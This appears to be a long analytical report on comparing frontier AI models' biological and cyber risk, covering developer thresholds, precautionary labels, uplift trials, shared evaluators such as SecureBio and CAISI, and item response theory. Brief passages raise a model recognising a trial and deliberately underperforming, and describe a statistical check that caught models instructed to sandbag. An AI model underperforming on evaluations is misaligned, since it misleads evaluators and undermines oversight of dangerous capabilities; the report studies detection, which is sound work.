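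A developer can also change the meaning of its own label. Until May 2026, CB-2 applied to models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave such help, but it judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold because the literal reading didn't match the risk the policy was meant to address. Anthropic (2026) then revised the wording in version 3.3 of the policy to match that risk more closely.

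The revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, because replacing a rare specialist is a much higher bar than giving significant help, but easier in another, because the damage now only has to be comparable to COVID-19. "Below CB-2" therefore means something different for Claude Opus 4.7 in April than for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Even careful comparisons can miss such a change. The paper by Anterola and colleagues, which appeared in July, uses the old wording.

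Cyber tests give the clearest example of a risk label that doesn't match capability. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and started a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold after Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in February. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by this much about one time in six, so the result doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was stronger. But it gives no reason to think Mythos Preview was weaker, which is what a reader would conclude from the labels alone.

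A model with no label may still have protections, because a threshold shows only what the company has said it will do. Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it may take measures the policy doesn't require, including pausing development.

### "Treated as High" and "cannot rule out"

Developers made several of the best-known classifications as a precaution. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying, when it released Claude Opus 4, that its stronger protections were "precautionary and provisional" and that it could not clearly rule out the risks they were designed for. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

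Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that, the model needed stronger protections, even if no one had shown that it had crossed a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and it too began to put safeguards in place before it had a measurement.

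A developer's statement can have one of three meanings:

- *Ruled out*: the developer thinks it has good evidence that the capability is absent.
- *Not ruled out*: the evidence is compatible with the capability being present or absent.
- *Reached*: the developer thinks the model has the capability.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, says the company had since gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. The change in wording reflects what OpenAI had learned, and doesn't necessarily mean the model had become more capable in those weeks.

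The label also depends on how readily a company takes precautions, so a more cautious company can give its model a more worrying label than another company gives an equally capable one. Suppose two companies have the same evidence about equally capable models, and both put the chance that their model has crossed a threshold at 20%. If one company applies protections whenever the chance exceeds 10%, it will treat its model as above the threshold. If the other waits until crossing is more likely than not, it will report that its model is below the threshold.

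A precautionary label also does not rank models within one company. OpenAI treated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High in biology, although they came out eight months apart. Once one model has the label, later and stronger models get the same label until they approach the next level.

"Cannot rule out" is still somewhat informative, because a developer is unlikely to say it about a very weak model. It suggests that the developer's tests no longer give strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. In the Shanghai framework's first round of testing, in 2025, researchers similarly could not rule out that most of the models they tested were past the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and they said that stronger claims would need more detailed work. If evaluators in several countries can't rule out the capability in most leading models, the statement can't be used to identify the most dangerous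 one.

### Two numerical triggers

Readers also have to check thresholds stated as numbers, even though numbers seem to avoid these wording problems. Two numerical examples from Anthropic's uplift trials show what to check.

Anterola and colleagues report on trials that tested whether a model helps people write better laboratory protocols. They found that people scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group when they used Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high when they used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had chosen a factor of two in advance as its signal for concern. Anthropic later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

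It is tempting to see a steady approach to the threshold that stopped just short of it. But the trials were small, and the figures come without confidence intervals. For a ratio *R* of two group averages, a rough 95% interval runs from *R*/*f* to *R* × *f*, where

*f* = exp(1.96 × √(*c*₁²/*n*₁ + *c*₂²/*n*₂)).

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and *c* is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the group's average score. Suppose *n* is 10 and *c* is 0.5. These values are invented but plausible for a small trial.

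1. For each group, *c*²/*n* = 0.25/10 = 0.025.
2. The sum is 0.05, and its square root is 0.224.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.438, so *f* is 1.55.
4. The interval for 1.97 therefore runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for 1.82 from about 1.2 to 2.8.

On these assumptions, the result for Opus 4.5 is compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a threefold one, so whether it falls just below or just above two is a matter of chance. Anthropic would need roughly 300 people with each model to distinguish 1.82 from 1.97 with the same spread, even if both trials shared one comparison group. The dip with Opus 4.6 could also be noise. Anterola and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed.

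Doubling a score also doesn't necessarily double the risk. For example, a task might have ten steps that must all go right, with the score being the share of steps a person gets right. If help multiplies that share by 1.97, from 20% to about 39%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in ten million to one in 11,000, assuming the steps are independent. The same factor applied to a share of 45% raises it to about 89%, and the chance of completing the task rises from about one in 3,000 to almost one in three. A factor of two can therefore be nearly harmless or very serious, depending on where people started and how many errors they can make and still complete the task. To judge a trial, readers need both groups' scores and the number of fatal errors as well as the ratio.

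The second trigger is the fivefold uplift over a 25% baseline that Ho and Berg could not interpret. Anthropic set it for Claude Opus 4 in a different trial, on planning how to acquire a weapon. A score can reach *k* times the baseline only if the baseline is no higher than the maximum score divided by *k*. For a factor of five on a scale of 0 to 100%, the comparison group would have to score 20% or less.

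Better search engines and better-trained participants raise the baseline and so make the threshold harder to reach, which gives the developer an odd incentive to strengthen the baseline. The developer could avoid this problem by stating, before the trial, the score that would count as dangerous and the range of the scale.

The two triggers also can't be compared with each other. Opus 4.5's result of 1.97 is very close to two and far from five, but the factors apply to different tasks. Neither factor can be applied to another developer's trial unless the task, scoring and participants are the same.

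### An attempt at common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the three main companies' thresholds into shared minimums that an outsider could check. A company could still set a stricter threshold. For biology, they looked for an agreed test result above which every developer would have to add protections.

The lower-level thresholds agree only in their wording. OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google's single level all concern people with limited expertise or resources, and the paper treats them as versions of one scenario, in which a novice works with a known agent. But in its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic called CB-1 too loosely specified for anyone to judge with confidence whether a model crosses it.

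At the upper level, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a model that helps experts develop new weapons, but OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that works alone. Google has published no equivalent threshold, so it may have left a model unlabelled at this level because it had no label to apply.

Anterola and colleagues used a six-step method from the non-profit SaferAI to turn the shared lower scenario into a number. The method splits an attack into stages, estimates the chance of success at each stage with and without AI, and combines the estimates into an expected harm. They could not complete it for biology because they lacked three inputs.

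The first is a suitable test for the trigger, one that models have not saturated, that people outside one company accept, and that covers the whole path from plan to harm. VCT has the first two properties but covers only part of the path. OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats are saturated. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole path, but nobody else can repeat them. In cybersecurity, the 32-step simulated attack has all three properties, and the paper proposes any complete attack within 100 million tokens as the trigger.

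Estimates of biological risk also lack a historical baseline. Analysts can check estimates of cyberattacks against decades of incidents, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their rate is effectively zero. Experts can estimate how likely a novice would be to succeed at some stage of an attack, but they have no record of real attempts to check those estimates against.

The last gap is in the expert estimates, which would have to cover the stages where practical skill and physical obstacles hold people back, because better information at the planning stage may leave the overall chance of success almost unchanged. RAND has compared attack plans that people wrote with and without AI, but it scored each plan as a whole. Nobody has yet published a set of estimates that covers every stage and that several companies accept.

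Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible biological minimum but do not set one. Protections would become mandatory if simulations based on the expert estimates put the increase in the chance of success above a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile. This most naturally means that protections would be required if one simulation in ten exceeded the factor. The rule would still be precautionary, but the degree of precaution would be explicit and the same for every company, whereas "cannot rule out" leaves the tolerance unstated.

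A sceptic could object that the result would still rest on guesses that nobody can check, and that the formula makes them look more exact than they are. The paper largely concedes this, describing what its estimates would be as structured expert opinion. A simpler rule would require protections for any model that beats the median expert on VCT, a test every developer could run now. But many models since early 2024 would have crossed that line, including some that few people consider dangerous, so crossing it would be a reason to investigate further, not a measure of risk. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level VCT performance as a precondition that leading models already meet.

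For now, a reader can compare models on the lower scenario that the thresholds share, a novice with a known agent. This means looking at what the evidence shows about that scenario for each model, using the same baseline for all of them, rather than comparing whether each model is High or CB-1.

### Conclusions that the results don't support

A risk label is useful only if the developer explains how the test results led to it. In 2025 the three companies with the most detailed reports often omitted this explanation. OpenAI said in its system card for o3 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices with known threats, which would have met its High threshold. It did not explain which results kept o3 below that threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people get past the main bottlenecks, but the only figures it gave were from multiple-choice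 tests.

Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below the threshold that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 scored lower than Opus 4. The lower scores show only that Sonnet 4 was the weaker model. If Opus 4 was well above the threshold, Sonnet 4 could have been above it too.

The review that faulted Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that all three companies drew reassuring conclusions from strong results without explaining why those results were reassuring. Ho and Berg were less critical of Anthropic. They thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but considered the protections for Opus 4 largely justified.

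These positions are compatible because adding protections and declaring a model safe require different evidence. If tests are too weak to rule out a danger, that alone may justify a precaution, but the tests can't support a claim that the model is safe. A gap between results and conclusion is therefore more worrying when a developer declares a model safe than when it adds protections. Reports containing such safety claims deserve most of a reader's attention.

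OpenAI has since started to state more in advance. Its recent cards give indicative scores for several biology tests, so readers can at least see when a result passes the indicative score. It has also introduced safety cases, which require the company to set out its argument.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from test thresholds. It based its first policy on if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeded a certain capability level would need stricter safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for a strong overall argument instead. In return, it now publishes Risk Reports, which cover capabilities, threats and protections together, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

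This flexibility is reasonable because a fixed test score can become meaningless within months, as saturated benchmarks show, and a company that sticks to it may ignore a real danger or restrict a harmless model. But readers can check a fixed score, whereas they have to trust whoever makes an overall judgement. Anthropic warns that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until third parties do so, a label based on an overall argument is harder to compare with a rival's than one based on stated scores, even if the argument is a better basis for the label.

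### Clauses about rivals

The protections that follow from a threshold may depend on what other companies do. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

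Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the more demanding recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

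According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic will still maintain at least its ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds after the change, regardless of what competitors do. Stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model that has reached CB-2, are conditional.

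Google's framework says that its measures will reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations protect their models to a similar degree, but it has no clause for relaxing those measures. Meta's 2025 threshold itself depended on rivals' models, because a model can't "uniquely" enable a scenario that another available model also enables.

The case for such clauses is strongest when the rival model is open-weight. If anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help, a filter on a second model mostly inconveniences biologists with legitimate questions. The case is weaker when the rival is only roughly comparable, because models with the same benchmark score may differ in how much they help in practice. It is also weaker when the rival is closed, because its developer can add filters later. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could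 let standards weaken across the industry, as each company uses the others to justify its own.

A fixed baseline date limits this drift, but only for the label. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a model rated High today stays High even if rivals catch up. The rival clause applies to the safeguards, so a future OpenAI model could have the same label as GPT-5.5 but weaker protection. Someone comparing hazards therefore has to check which safeguards are in force at the time and whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment.

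## Using results from one evaluator that tested every model

Most of the difficulties in comparing system cards arise because each developer tests its own models in its own way. Many of these difficulties disappear when one evaluator tests all the models by the same procedure. Every model gets the same questions in the same format, the evaluator marks all the answers the same way, and any threshold it sets means the same thing for every model.

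Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks, but readers can't compare the companies' own VCT scores because the companies didn't all run the same version.

### Who runs common tests on biology

SecureBio, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all tested models from several developers on biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the yellow and red lines the laboratory developed with Concordia AI. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compares models released between November 2022 and April 2025. OpenAI has tested some of its rivals' open-weight models.

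| Evaluator | Models | Biological capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Models from nine companies, over more than three years | VCT, ABC-Bench and others |
| Justen | 27 | Eight benchmarks, ten runs each |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 18 from seven developers | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, and hazardous knowledge |
| RAND | Seven agents in one study | Choosing a suitable biological AI tool for a task |
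| UK AI Security Institute | Five in May 2024 | Questions on biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, o3 and rivals' open-weight models | Tests from its own risk assessments |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and its main rivals | None specifically on biology |

SecureBio's dashboard is the best place to start for current models, because SecureBio adds new ones as they are released. The dashboard also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general capability.

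SecureBio's April 2026 tests show that which model leads can depend on the test. The pre-release GPT-5.5 had the top score on VCT. On World-Class Biology, it beat every other developer's models but not some of OpenAI's older ones. It matched or beat GPT-5.4 on each of ABC-Bench's three agentic tasks but didn't have the top score on any. SecureBio finds that models do best on ABC-Bench tasks that are well documented and consist mostly of writing code, and that they stay closer to the level of human experts on tasks that call for biological creativity.

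Justen's results cover older models but more benchmarks. Without tools, the best models beat the expert baselines on the text-only VCT, CloningScenarios and the biology questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Three of the eight benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, showed signs of saturation.

The Shanghai tests left out some of the most important models. The laboratory tested OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the three omitted models were available before testing ended on 10 July 2025. Its tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how readily a model refused to answer, so a low score could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to provide it.

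RAND tested a narrower skill, the use of specialised biological software. Its researchers asked seven agents to choose tools and studied in detail how agents worked with two of the tools. The results help show whether a general-purpose model can operate such software, but they provide little evidence about the laboratory troubleshooting that VCT covers.

OpenAI's comparison dates from August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further to maximize its biological capability. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. They concluded that, compared with other developers' open-weight models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability marginally but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it supported the decision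 to release the model. Still, the study is a rare case of a developer running its own biological risk tests on competitors' models.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, seems unlikely to add shared tests soon. According to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times reports a second aim, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but describes no programme of model tests. The lab will have trusted access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could run such tests later. But the two companies have committed up to £200 million in credits and other support, compared with £100 million from the government, which could make it awkward for the lab to rank their models.

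The UK AI Security Institute is a more likely source of shared tests. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million from the same package, partly for testing.

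### Problems that remain

The evaluator may have better access to some models than to others. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off, and the model refused only 0.1% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Claude Opus 4 answered too few to show that it knows more than GPT-5.5.

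On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, so it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 64% if it had answered every question. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%, which gives a range of about 51% to 58% regardless of how SecureBio scored the refusals. This range falls entirely within GPT-5.4's, so the results can't show which model has more biology knowledge.

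On agentic tasks, a model may refuse and still continue working. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at one ABC-Bench task but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. An evaluator who dropped those attempts would have ignored evidence of capability.

A uniform procedure can also suit one model better than another. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests of general capability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% on a mathematics competition with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50%, but the laboratory ran it only with reasoning off. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons before answering, scored 86.7%. A reader who overlooked the settings would think Anthropic's newer model was worse at mathematics than the older one, and would overestimate o4-mini's lead. The evaluator can reduce this problem by running each model in several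 modes and publishing its best result as well as its result under the shared settings.

Some evaluators don't name the models they test. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, left them anonymous in its May 2024 results. Anonymous results can show how fast the field is progressing, and companies may be more willing to give access if their models aren't named, but readers can't use these results to choose between two named models.

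Publication can also come late. According to CAISI, its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in December 2025, 36 days after the model's release. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days but didn't release the results until nine days later, on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). By then anyone could have downloaded the model. A common test run after an open-weight model's release can inform later decisions, but it can't prevent people from obtaining that model.

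### CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2

CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cyber work. It was clearly behind the best closed American models on cyber and software tasks, but not on every test of scientific knowledge:

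| Test, score in % | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
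| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

This comparison also helps check the developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote that test and has not published it, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet.

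The results include no separate score for biological capability. GPQA and FrontierScience contain some biology, but they mix it with physics and chemistry, and neither tests laboratory troubleshooting. CAISI did publish results on how often the models answered sensitive biological questions, but that test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy. A model that readily gives wrong answers would look worse on it than a knowledgeable model that refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models, 12 of them American and six Asian, on the same biology prompts, but it also measures refusals rather than knowledge.

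CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking also included no benchmark specifically on biology. CAISI ran seven models on eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, general knowledge and mathematics. Its tests therefore provide a good common comparison of these Chinese models in those four areas, but don't measure how hazardous they are in biology.

### Item response theory

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. IRT estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, whereas an average score treats all questions alike.

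In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, a model has an ability *θ* and a question has a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance *p* of answering correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance, for instance, means odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*.

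The logarithm of the odds that a model answers a question correctly is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the log-odds are zero and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the ability is higher, the chance is above 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed answers.

CAISI fitted its overall scale to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and made a separate scale for cyber capabilities. The models didn't all have to answer every question. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive Diamond and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole test.

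CAISI reports abilities in points, with 400 points corresponding to ten times the odds. A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*D*/400). Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving a task and another is 200 points ahead:

1. A 50% chance means odds of 1.
2. A lead of 200 points multiplies them by 10^(200/400), the square root of ten, which is 3.16.
3. The stronger model's chance is 3.16/(1 + 3.16) = 0.76, or about 76%.

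The same lead looks smaller on easier or harder tasks. If the weaker model has a 90% chance of success, the stronger one has about 97%, and if the weaker model has a 10% chance, the stronger one has about 26%. A gap of seven percentage points on an easy test can represent the same difference in ability as a gap of 26 points on a test of medium difficulty.

CAISI chose this version of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well. This version assumes that all questions are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. A more flexible version multiplies *θ* − *δ* by a number *a*, the question's discrimination. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 200 points higher, the chance is 91% with *a* = 2 but only 64% with *a* = 0.5. In the flexible version, a badly written question on which strong models do barely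 better than weak ones has a discrimination near zero, so it has little influence on the estimated abilities.

Ellison and colleagues used IRT to find the difficult biology questions that are still informative. An evaluator could build a new common test from such questions.

An evaluator that tests every model might not need many questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the method to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions on refusals, truthfulness and related behaviour. They reduced the questions to three tests of 25 each, which gave nearly the same estimates as the full set. A short biology test chosen this way would be cheaper to run and would expose fewer hazardous questions. But Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need fresh calibration, so a short test can't be left unchanged for years.

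An evaluator with results for each question can also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but answering harder ones, which may mean it is holding back. Rivera and colleagues told models to underperform on certain categories of question, and their check caught 90% of these runs while falsely flagging 10% of honest ones. A model that underperformed equally on everything looked like a weaker model, and catching most of those cases required a comparison with the model's earlier results. Models that have learned through training to underperform would probably be harder to detect.

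### Linking two tests

IRT can also compare models that took different tests, as long as at least one other model took both. Suppose model A took only test 1 and scored 76%. Model C took only test 2 and scored 40%. Model B took both, and scored 50% on test 1 and 20% on test 2. For simplicity, assume the questions within each test are equally hard. The log-odds of a score *p*, in points, are then 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

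1. B's score of 50% means that the difficulty of test 1 equals B's ability. Set both at 0 points.
2. B's score of 20% on test 2 is worth −241 points, so test 2 is 241 points harder.
3. A's score of 76% on test 1 is worth 200 points, so A is 200 points above B.
4. C's score of 40% on test 2 is worth −70 points. Since that test's difficulty is 241, C is 171 points above B.

A is therefore only 29 points ahead of C, although its score was almost twice as high. The method predicts that A would have scored about 44% on test 2, compared with C's 40%.

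The lead is also very uncertain. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error in points is roughly

SE = 174/√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

With 100 questions in each test, the standard errors of the four scores are about 35, 43, 41 and 36 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 78, which is the standard error of A's lead. The 95% margin is therefore about 150 points either way, so A's lead of 29 points could easily be due to chance. The margin would have been about 110 points if A and C had both taken test 1. It would also be close to 110 if ten models like B had taken both tests, instead of only one.

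Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on LAB-Bench and its rebuilt version, LABBench2. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model. If a model scored 80% on the old test (an invented figure) and 54% on the new one, the new test would appear to be about 213 points harder. If another model fell from 80% to 34%, the new test would appear to be about 356 points harder. Linking the two benchmarks through only one of these models could therefore cause an error of more than 100 points in the placement of every model that had taken only the new test.

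The linking model must also be the same version, with the same settings, on both tests. If it had web search on only one of them, the other test would seem harder than it is. It also has to get some questions right and some wrong on each test, because a score of 0% or 100% shows that the test is very hard or very easy for the model, but not how hard or how easy.

### When linking fails

If no model took both tests, the method can't compare the models that took one with the models that took the other. The predicted answers depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty, so adding 300 points to the ability of every model that took the second test, and 300 to the difficulty of every question on it, would leave the predictions unchanged. More questions or more runs wouldn't help. A chain of tests can work, with one model taking the first and second tests and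 a different model taking the second and third, but each link adds error.

Human experts might seem to offer a way around this, since many biology benchmarks have an expert baseline. Justen put different benchmarks on one scale by calculating

(model's score − expert score) / (1 − expert score),

which is 0 for a model at the expert level and 1 for a perfect score. But the result depends heavily on who the experts were. With refusals left out, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% on VCT, where the baseline was 22.1%, and 43.1% on the written version of ProtocolQA, where it was 54%. The formula gives 0.49 and −0.24. The same model appears to be halfway from expert to perfect on one test and well below expert level on the other. The VCT baseline represents individual experts and the ProtocolQA baseline a consensus of several, so part of this contrast comes from the baselines. Experts could link two tests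 properly only if the same people, or a very similar group, took both.

Linking also fails if the tests measure different skills. CAISI's results for two software tests show how misleading a single scale can be. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 12 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. If we treat the questions in each test as equally hard, these leads convert to nearly the same number of points on a single scale, 138 and 134. But the same calculation puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.2 by 58 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 278 on PortBench, a difference too large to be chance. The tests may require different skills, or some models may have seen parts of the public SWE-Bench problems in training. In either case, nobody could have predicted GPT-5.5's lead on PortBench from its lead on SWE-Bench Verified.

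Questions within one benchmark can measure different things. WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that a model should answer. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, found that results on the harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while results on the harmless ones had more to do with general reasoning. Rivera and colleagues needed three separate abilities to describe results on eight safety benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks ranked models in nearly opposite orders because one rewarded refusing harmful requests and another rewarded answering harmless ones, so averaging the scores would have hidden how models did on each.

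This is a serious limit for biology. Bryce Cai of SecureBio explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each of the group's tests aims to measure one specific capability. That design is good for finding out where a model could help an attacker, but it makes a model's VCT score uncertain evidence of how it would do on protein design. An evaluator can fit several abilities instead of one, but this requires more models that have taken all the tests, and it produces a profile of each model rather than a single ranking.

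Open-weight models could provide many of the missing links between tests that measure similar skills. Anyone can run a model such as gpt-oss-120b, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each run it on their private biology tests and publish its score next to their own models' scores without revealing anything about the questions. They would have to give it the same tools and computing budget as their own models. They should also use several open-weight models, because relying on only one leaves a wide margin of error.

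## Estimating biological capability from general capability

Item response theory can place a model on a biological scale only if the model has a score on at least one biological test. Many models have none, but do have scores in mathematics, coding and general science. Models that do well on these benchmarks usually do well on biological ones too. A reader can therefore work out how the two kinds of score are related in other models that have both, and use that relationship to make a first estimate for the untested model.

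### How closely biological scores follow general ones

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the relationship for WMDP. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, and they compared 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.
2. They turned these into one capability score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation.
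3. They ranked the models by capability score and by WMDP score, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orders, and 0 means no relationship.

The rank correlation was 0.875 for WMDP's biology part, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a low WMDP score as safer. Biology scores correlated even more closely with training compute, at 0.911.

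The correlation is probably lower for current models on a harder test. The 26 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. WMDP is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, like some of the benchmarks behind the capability score. Scores on VCT, which uses practical problems and photographs, may follow general capability less closely. Justen found that the best score on the text-only VCT more than quadrupled in about three years, while general scores also rose. But two scores that both rise over time will correlate even if one poorly predicts the other among models released in the same month.

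In newer figures from Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between ordinary benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's method note swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Biology isn't one of the categories, so 0.68 is probably the better guide to how well a single coding or mathematics score predicts a biological one. An index built from many benchmarks should predict better. Epoch AI's own index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, though this is somewhat inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index. The individual correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96.

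Even a high correlation can leave a large error. If the biological scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of SD, and their correlation with general capability is *r*, the models typically miss the line by about

SD × √(1 − *r*²).

If biological scores had a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), estimates based on general capability would have a typical error of 5.8 points at a correlation of 0.875 and 8.8 points at a correlation of 0.68.

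The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each point on a general index adds one point to the VCT score, and models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 5 points. A sample whose index values have a standard deviation of 15 will show a correlation of 0.95. A sample of leading models with a standard deviation of 4 will show only 0.62, although the line and the scatter are the same. The scatter in points, not the correlation, therefore indicates how far off a prediction is likely to be.

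Recent biological results do not give a clear ranking of strong models. Of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on MBCT with 59.3% and first on World-Class Biology with 47.9%. On the text-only VCT it scored 50.5%, the same as the older Kimi K2.6 and behind at least four other models. One of these, Inkling 1T, was 7.5 points behind Kimi K3 on MBCT but 5 points ahead on VCT. Because the tests have only 200 and 107 questions, chance alone could produce a swing of about 16 points, so this 12.5-point swing is not strong evidence against a single underlying ability. On 107 questions, a model whose true ability lay exactly on the line could still typically miss it by almost 5 points.

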